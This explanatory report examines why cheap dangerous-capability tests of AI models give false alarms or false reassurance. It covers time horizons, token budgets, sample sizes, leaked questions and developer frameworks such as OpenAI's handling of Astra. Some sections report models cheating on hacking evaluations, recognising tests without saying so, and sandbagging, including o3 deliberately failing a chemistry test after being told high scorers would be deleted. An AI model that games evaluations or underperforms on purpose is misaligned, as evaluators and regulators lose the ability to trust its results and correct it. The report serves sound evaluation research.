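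Loss is least informative about specific skills, because it is an average over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns virology, and further training halves the model's loss on those tokens alone. If the model's average loss was 0.76, it would fall by 0.00004, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell every two hours in 2026. A test text made of code may contain no virology tokens.

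### Time horizons

Time horizons measure the finished model, including what it learned in reinforcement learning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate one. METR hires skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

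chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. With invented values of two hours for h and 1.5 for b, the model would succeed on 89% of half-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be only 48 minutes.

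A model's horizon is an average, and its reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be completely reliable at some tasks longer than its horizon, and an attacker needs it to succeed only at the tasks that matter for the attack.

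A full measurement takes about 1,000 runs, which could finish in a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether the model earned its score or exploited a flaw in the scoring. This takes far more work than looking up a loss figure, but the results let a regulator compare models from different companies, and outside evaluators can do the measurement without access to training data.

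Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also warn, in the post's full title, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already said in May that its previous tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

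Part of the difficulty is that someone has to time people doing the tasks. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $3,240. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 270 hours. A single attempt would then take nearly seven working weeks, longer than most developers wait between models, and cost more than $32,000.

Scores on software tasks do not carry over directly to other fields. METR found similar exponential trends elsewhere but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Models also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it against fixed criteria. So the standard time horizon measures skills fairly close to those needed for hacking, which is part of the test, and much further from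 those needed for laboratory biology.

Evaluators can also measure a horizon under a spending cap. They limit the model's spending to a fixed fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, then find the longest tasks at which it still succeeds half the time. Horizons have kept growing quickly even under a cap of 1/32, which allows $3.75 for each hour of work by a person paid $120 an hour. The cap makes models easier to compare because the result no longer depends on how much the evaluator happened to spend. But a capped result is a poor basis for ruling out danger, because a well-funded attacker could pay the full human price and get more from the model.

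### AI research tasks

A general benchmark comes close to directly testing one dangerous ability, automated AI research. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024 and later included in its time-horizon tests, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster or training a better small model under tight limits. Each attempt gets a score for the quality of its solution, so evaluators can see how far a model surpasses a human expert as well as whether it passes.

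In the original experiment, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the humans narrowly overtook them. This was somewhat reassuring, because people still made better use of extra time. Kinniment and colleagues have since found that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so a developer can no longer use such tasks to show that its model lacks the ability.

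The remaining human advantage over models appears on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative but expensive to produce, because experts have to read every answer.

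A regulator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up a company's research may eventually have to look inside the company. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026 and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This kind of evidence bears more directly on the danger than any benchmark does, but the public and other evaluators cannot check most of it.

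### Whether general ability is enough

The case for relying on general measures is that models usually gain dangerous abilities as they improve more widely. The models that did best on AISI's hacking tests were also among the best at most other things. If every developer reported one number in the same way, officials could compare dozens of models, and a sudden change in that number could prompt further tests before anyone knew what to test for. General tests are also safer to share because their tasks contain nothing about weapons.

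A low general score can sometimes support a rule-out result too. A model that rarely completes ten-minute tasks is very unlikely to manage a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours. METR's template for developers includes cut-offs on general benchmarks. Inferring safety from low scores works best for dangers that require a model to work alone for a long time. It works less well for advice, because a model that is poor at working alone could still answer a novice's question about a failed experiment.

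Even general measures give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration, perhaps because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A regulator relying on that test would have missed the acceleration.

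Specific skills vary more. A single score would have hidden the uneven biology results of gpt-oss-120b, which did well on pathogens and badly on laboratory protocols. If a developer removed dangerous biology from its training data, the model could also be very capable in general but of little use for weapons, and a general measure would raise a false alarm.

Specially trained models create the opposite error, which is worse. Someone could download an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters and train it on a billion more tokens about one subject. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 10²⁰ operations for this extra training, less than 0.01% of the original 9 × 10²⁴. The model's total compute, average loss and horizon on software tasks would barely change, but its skill in that subject might improve a great deal, and only a test in that subject would detect the improvement.

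Some models barely register on these scales. A model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text might help design a pathogen but be unable to write a sentence or fix a program. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, partly allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of the general threshold.

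## How can a cheap test give the wrong answer?

A test can miss a real danger (false reassurance) or suggest one that doesn't exist (a false alarm). False reassurance can lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm can delay the release of a harmless model, and after enough false alarms officials may stop acting on the test.

When a cheap test serves as a first screen, missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm. A fuller test will probably correct a false alarm, but nobody runs one if the screen finds nothing. A screen should therefore err on the side of false alarms, and only some of the cheap tests do.

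| Cheap test | Error it risks more | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry questions | False alarm | A model can know the answers and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory |
| Tests of the parts of replication | False alarm | A model can pass each part and fail to combine them |
| Simulated networks without defenders | False alarm | Well-run networks are harder to attack |
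| Hacking tests on a small budget | False reassurance | Runs end before the model has finished |
| Compute, loss and general benchmarks | False reassurance | Extra training in one field barely changes the average |

These are only tendencies. A biology question set can also give false reassurance, for instance if the model refuses half the questions.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a test has failed only with the instructions, tools and budget that the evaluator supplied, and someone else may supply better ones. Unless the model cheated or had already seen the answers, its real ability is at least as high as its score, allowing for chance.

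A test with weak elicitation can greatly understate a model's capabilities. The jump from 5% to 100% that Barnett and Thiergart describe on one hacking benchmark is an extreme case. More typically, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of about 33% with a simple scaffold on the software repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. The best scaffolds often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing test cases. An attacker who knows the target can tailor tools to it in the same way, so these higher scores are still relevant to risk. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

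Larger token budgets also raise scores, but the gain varies widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit as many answers as they liked. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to this larger amount.

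| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
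| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly moved even with about 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Because results are this uneven, a regulator cannot correct a low-budget score by adding a standard amount.

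Extra submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best submission scored 9.3 points higher than the first when the models got no feedback, and 25.2 points higher when they were told whether each answer was right. Hackers often get that kind of feedback immediately because they can see whether a break-in worked, while someone growing cells may wait days for it.

Small token budgets are most misleading in hacking tests. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A low budget affects the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. In AISI's *More compute, more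 capability*, no model finished the 32-step network attack with less than 30 million tokens.

AISI also calculated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a regulator who saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

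Reading published research costs even less than running a test, but much of it concerns models that better ones have already overtaken. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The models in the median paper trailed the best one available at the time of testing by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight models improve by 13.3 points a year, and at that pace the gap is about nine months of progress. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the test date, so readers often cannot tell how old a reassuring result is.

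### What it costs to allow for missed ability

Developers usually reply that they leave a safety margin, test again later, and test versions of the model that do not refuse requests. Each helps with part of the problem.

Testing a version of the model that does not refuse removes one obvious cause of low scores, but a poor scaffold or a small budget can still lower them. The developer also has to produce this version, which is more dangerous than the product, and then protect it.

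A developer using a safety margin raises the alarm at a score well below the level it considers dangerous. The right size for the margin is hard to choose. The scaffold result above implies a factor of about two, and AISI's time horizons imply a factor of about seven. A regulator worried about 14-hour hacking tasks who had only results from tests with small token limits would have to act at two hours, and would raise many false alarms over models that gain less from extra tokens. A margin based on last year's models may also be too small for this year's, since newer models tend to gain more.

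Retesting means paying for the test again, and it finds the problem only after release, when nobody can recall an open-weight model.

It is also unclear when evaluators have tried hard enough to bring out a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance. It considers having evaluators make more effort than a likely attacker would, but judges this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. Yet attackers can spend months on a model that evaluators had for a week. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models. At $120 an hour, that is roughly $9,600 to $14,400, more than the illustrative $6,400 for running a whole hacking test.

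AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the point beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve new tasks. It also hopes to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. If that worked, it would remove much of the conflict between cost and accuracy, but the methods are still in development.

### Small samples

Ten straight failures, as the cost calculations showed, still allow a true success rate of up to about 26%. In general, the highest rate p that is compatible with n independent failures at 95% confidence is:

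p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples, p is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, or about 3% for 100 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000.

A 3% ceiling still allows for a success rate of 3%, at which an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It follows from the formula that, however many failures the evaluator has seen, the result is compatible with a model that would probably succeed at least once for an attacker making the same number of attempts.

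Strong assurance takes a much larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, evaluators need about 58 consecutive failed runs for each attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means about 5,800 runs, and few evaluators come close to that number. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a single task would cost about $58,000.

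How much a low success rate matters depends on how easily an attacker can try again after failing. A hacker may be able to try again within minutes, so a success rate of 1% can be enough. Someone who fails at a biological experiment loses weeks and materials, and may attract attention. Ten or even a hundred clean test results in a row are therefore much weaker evidence against rare but severe harm from hacking than from laboratory work.

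The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all failed because of the same broken tool or misleading instruction, a hundred failures provide little more evidence than one, because repeating a test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct weak elicitation.

Small samples also cause false alarms. Suppose the threshold is success in half of all attempts and the model's true success rate is 40%. In a test with ten attempts, the model would still reach the threshold about 37% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this error by running more attempts on borderline models, which costs little because the task is already built.

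### Leaked questions and broken rules

Some errors push scores up. Once test questions and their answers are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40 of every 100 questions and has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 in the test. It will score about 30 + 0.4 × 70, or 58%. If the experts scored 50%, the leak alone lifts the model above their score and triggers a false alarm.

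A developer might also train on a benchmark deliberately. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that this is one possible explanation when every model scores 95%. Developers have less incentive to do this for a dangerous-capability test than for an ordinary benchmark, because a high score can bring restrictions. But hacking tests serve as both, because companies also sell models for security work and want them to look skilled.

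Evaluators can protect a test by keeping the questions private, as AISI does with its own hacking challenges. A model that does well on a public set and badly on a private one of similar difficulty was probably trained on the public questions. But outsiders cannot check whether private questions are any good, and other evaluators have to write their own. The questions may not stay private either, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives them whenever somebody tests it.

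Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model checked for cheating tried it in some of its hacking runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its figures. This review slows down testing, but a cheap automated test without it is more likely to give a false alarm.

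How evaluators count cheating can matter more than anything else about the test. METR (2026) reported these estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

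Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 looked roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. METR did not endorse any of the three numbers. Counting cheating as success exaggerates the skill that the task was meant to measure. Counting it as failure can hide real ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly had none been available. The direction of the error therefore depends on the scoring rule, which a short summary may not mention.

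### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

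This measures what models can notice when asked. It does not show that they think about the question unprompted or act on the answer. The real-use transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. Li and colleagues also found that about 11% of the variation in the models' judgements depended on which model had written the transcript, enough to change the rankings in earlier methods. They only partly corrected for this.

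What a model writes during a test is a poor guide to whether it has recognized the test. In AISI tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That drop could mean that the newer model recognized tests less often or that it said so less often, since the Opus figures show that recognition can rise while mentions of it fall.

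A model that recognizes a capability test can make the result wrong if it also sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 took a chemistry test containing a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. IAPS reports that o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Because the researchers had set up the motive, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but is weak evidence of how often models do so in ordinary tests.

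Evaluators have had trouble catching sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two trained to underperform on certain tests and three honest. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, it had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of five right, still worse than chance. At $120 an hour, those 240 hours would have cost $28,800, far too much for a cheap test.

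Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so it did not show which models had been sandbagging. The second result may matter as much to a regulator as the first, because it means honest models can also have abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

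The contest was hard for the evaluators because their opponents had trained the models specifically to fool them. It may still have been too easy as a test, since ability that someone has deliberately trained a model to hide may be simpler to recover than ability that a model withholds without such training. The remedy also needs correct examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has examples of, say, an undiscovered type of software flaw.

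Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, weakens rule-out results more than any other kind of result. A model cannot fake a success by trying less hard, so a high score keeps most of its value as a warning. A low score could mean that the model is either unable or unwilling to do the task, and the usual checks, running more attempts or allowing a larger budget, do not show which. A model that recognises the test on the first attempt will probably recognise it on the hundredth, and a larger budget does not help if the model is not trying to succeed. Cheap tests are probably the easiest to recognise, since many of them reuse a fixed format and have a known right answer.

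### A model of late detection

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how gaps in testing delay the discovery of a danger. They assume that all dangers fall on a single scale, that tests can be ordered along it, and that evaluators judge a model by the most severe danger any test detects. In their account, tests have a detection rate, r, at each level of the scale and never give a positive result for a danger the model does not have.

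If r is constant and a model's true level is d units above the threshold, the formula for missing the crossing is:

chance of a miss = e^(−r × d)

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With r at 0.5, a model that reaches level 10 has an e^(−2.5), or 8%, chance of going undetected. They then lower r to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The exponent's size falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, so the chance of a miss rises to e^(−0.9), or about 40%.

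More testing also makes the warning come sooner. If danger rises by one unit per time step, quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay from 1.5 steps to 0.5. In the better-tested case, the chance of a miss is only about 10% even with the drop in funding, because strong tests cover the first unit above the threshold. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing becomes sparse, the tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time in both cases.

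Roughly speaking, a set of cheap tests that nearly every new model passes has many tests below the current level of ability and few above it. Bova and colleagues advise dividing a budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who concentrate on tests near the current level lose track as models advance, while concentrating on severe dangers makes them miss the trend that would have warned them. Evaluators who start late must also spend more in less time, and they know less about how fast the danger is growing.

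The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured r for a real test. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that inferring r would be difficult. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, biology and hacking skills do not fit on one scale. Because the model includes no false positives, it cannot help a regulator decide how many false alarms to accept in return for earlier warning. It is most useful as an argument about where to put tests, and its conclusion that a gap just above the threshold is especially harmful does not depend on the exact numbers.

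### Making developers state their assumptions

Most of these errors do their damage when a reader takes a score to mean more than it does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For a model that already exists, they list three:

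- **Threat modelling.** The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy validity.** A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one by another route.
- **Elicitation.** The evaluators have drawn out the abilities that matter.

Claims about future models require seven more assumptions. These include the familiar one about early warning signs and the assumption that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable.

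As in their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse by people than about tests for a model acting on its own. They think developers might be able to justify the first three for misuse. Under their proposal, development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

The proposal deals well with weak elicitation in misuse tests. A developer relying on a low hacking score would have to state, for example, that no likely attacker will use more than 50 million tokens per attempt, build a much better scaffold or obtain the weights. Experts can dispute each of these claims, using AISI's curves as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart's list, which they do not present as complete, omits sampling error and leaked questions. Both would be easy to add, because a developer knows how many attempts it ran and can search its training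 data for the questions.

Writing the assumptions down costs little compared with running more tests. Having experts review them costs more, and developers may reuse the same vague paragraphs for every model. A larger objection is that if nobody can currently justify the assumptions for autonomous models, applying the rule strictly would stop frontier development until somebody can. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence for high-risk systems. A government that does not could still adopt their more modest principle that, without justified assumptions, a result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself.

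Sandbagging is the hardest case for the proposal. A developer can declare that its model was trying, but the evaluators in Taylor's contest could not reliably tell whether models were sandbagging, even with 240 hours and permission to train them. The best evidence a developer could offer a reviewer today is that the model's score stayed low after training on correct answers, but the most novel dangers have no correct answers to train on.

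## How do developers get from a cheap test to a decision about release?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though a low test score can be wrong and a high one can mean little. METR and OpenAI have published policies that handle this in two stages, with a cheap screen for every model and an expensive study only for models that cross a preset threshold. EU rules include something similar to the cheap stage, called lighter-touch evaluation.

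Screening saves money only on models that don't go on to the expensive study. Suppose a developer screens ten models at $6,400 each, the price of the illustrative hacking test, and one of them goes on to a study that costs $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did. The total is about $1.96 million, compared with $19 million for studying all ten. If all ten models need the study, the developer saves nothing and spends an extra $64,000 on screening. The two prices come from different fields, but the same arithmetic applies to any cheap screen followed by an expensive study.

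### A template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that a smaller developer can copy and fill in. Under it, the developer treats a model as posing no catastrophic risk while three conditions hold:

- **General ability.** The model scores below a cut-off on every general benchmark in a set. METR's examples cover general knowledge, short factual questions, mathematics and programming.
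- **Ability close to the hazards.** The model also scores below a second set of cut-offs on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The biology examples are LAB-Bench's protocol questions and BioLP-bench.
- **Training data.** The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

The check on training data needs no test, because the developer knows what it used. It catches the DNA models that general benchmarks miss.

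If any condition fails, the stricter "Frontier Measures" take effect immediately, and the responsible team notifies the chief executive and an outside auditor. METR's two example lists contain eight benchmarks, so this rule will cause some false alarms. If a harmless model had an independent 5% chance of crossing each cut-off by luck, it would cross at least one about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the real rate would be lower.

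METR leaves the cut-offs blank but lists reference scores beside them. The table shows METR's scores for the two biology tests, and its last row contains invented cut-offs.

| | LAB-Bench protocol questions | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79% | 38.4% |
| Best model listed | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 33% (o1) |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 20% |
| Invented cut-off | 50% | 15% |

A model passes this screen only if it scores below every cut-off. METR wants the cut-offs well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, so the invented ones are below GPT-4o's scores. With a cut-off of 50% on the protocol questions, o1-preview and GPT-4o would both fail the screen and go on to fuller testing, although both did worse than the experts. A new model with 45% on the protocol questions and 12% on BioLP-bench would pass. One with 45% and 18% would fail on BioLP-bench alone. If the developer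 had used the experts' 79% as its cut-off, neither o1-preview nor GPT-4o would have gone on to fuller testing.

A cut-off is valid only for one version of a test and one way of scoring it. METR's figures are for multiple-choice protocol questions, and its model scores use "consensus@32", in which the model answers each question 32 times and evaluators grade its most common answer. OpenAI's version of the same test uses open-ended questions, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on it in 2026. A developer who compared that score with a 50% cut-off from the multiple-choice version would conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex was weaker than GPT-4o.

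The reference scores are also out of date. They come from 2024 models, and METR's example conservatively sets the general cut-offs below the best scores from early that year. Almost any serious new model would now exceed those cut-offs, so a developer who filled in the blanks this way would send nearly every new model to the costly stage.

Raising the cut-offs to a similar distance below today's best models would restore the savings but weaken the argument for safety. Being behind the frontier used to be reassuring because frontier models seemed fairly safe. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI no longer says this about its newest models. A developer using the template today would therefore need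 harder tests of the hazards themselves, with cut-offs that don't rise as frontier models improve.

If a model fails the screen, the template requires the developer to find tasks that the dangerous ability depends on and show that the model "robustly" cannot do them. This means trying what an attacker with the model's weights might try, including further training on harmful tasks. The developer can sometimes avoid part of this work by comparing the model's general ability with that of a model that has already been through the full process. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which abilities the evidence rules out. For any ability that remains, the developer has to add safeguards or halt development and deployment.

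METR also asks developers to publish two scores for each dangerous ability. If a model scores below the "early warning" score, the developer is confident that it lacks the ability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. A costly study can add most when a result falls between the two, because the cheap test then doesn't indicate whether the model has the ability.

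### OpenAI's process

OpenAI applies a similar design to frontier models. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of threat, and safeguards must be in place during development as well. The route from test to decision has up to six steps:

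1. **Scalable evaluations.** OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. **Capabilities Report.** Staff compile the scores, along with anything that affects how to read them, for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company.
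3. **The group's review.** The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence.
4. **Deep dive.** If the group wants more evidence, OpenAI commissions slower work such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.
5. **Safeguards Report.** For a model over a threshold, staff set out the protections and the evidence that they work. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the protections, or call for stronger ones or a more limited release.
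6. **Leadership's decision.** OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

If no score on the cheap tests reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude from those tests alone that the model is below High and recommend no further action. A score that reaches its threshold doesn't decide the outcome, because the group also considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence. The framework doesn't list the indicative thresholds, so a regulator who reads it can't tell how low a score has to be to clear a model.

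In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". It also discloses that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

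That policy is cautious and can also be cheap. OpenAI says it can reuse many safeguards from earlier releases. If suitable ones already exist, assuming that a model has a dangerous capability may cost less than a deep dive to find out whether it does. The safeguards protect the public either way, but a regulator may never learn what the model can do.

The two OpenAI documents also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But the governance framework's top two tiers for hacking and weapons are worded much like the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so the lower legal threshold does not by itself produce a more sensitive test.

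OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. When it assessed its Astra model in September, it still used the April 2025 definition of Critical.

### What triggers another round of testing

Deployment is the main trigger for OpenAI's process. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them. It also applies when conditions change, for example if OpenAI publishes a model's weights or lets customers train it further.

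Under METR's template, a developer repeats the full evaluation when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated this way, and at least every six months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so doubling the efficiency of training counts as doubling the compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a fourfold rise would take about seven months, and the six-month deadline would come first. Six months is a long time for hacking ability, which would grow about 2.4-fold between tests at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

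Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the same two thresholds, a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in further training. Its February 2025 version let internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve responses. Both companies have since revised these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of oversight as features that company frameworks share, although each company's approach is distinct.

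If compute triggers the tests, a regulator can predict when the next one is due. A trigger based on deployment covers changes that add no compute, such as publishing the weights, but makes the timing of tests depend on the company's launch plans.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level, Critical, in any category. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had the ability, but it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

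On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. For hacking, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI published three main kinds of evidence:

- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for software flaws that are already known.
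- **A private benchmark.** OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the public tasks in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- **Expert-led assessments.** Working against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

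In August, OpenAI only needed to know whether it could still rule the ability out, and a cheap test could have supplied most of the evidence. A model that gets full marks on a hacking benchmark has not failed at a prerequisite for the ability. The same score could not have supported the September finding, both because of the possible leak and because ExploitBench measures skill with known flaws. A model could be excellent at that and still be poor at discovering new ones.

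The private benchmark gave more direct evidence than a cheap test usually does, but partly by luck. Astra was working on real software, which contained more flaws than the 20 OpenAI had chosen, and it happened to find two of the others. Evaluators can't rely on that, so the expert-led work was the most direct evidence. Even that work covered only one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI had to infer from the results as a whole that Astra could do the same to "many" systems.

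The cheap tests were still worth running, because the extra protections began 25 days before the final designation. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the release had been delayed by some weeks, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face breach and partly to make sure the launch was safe.

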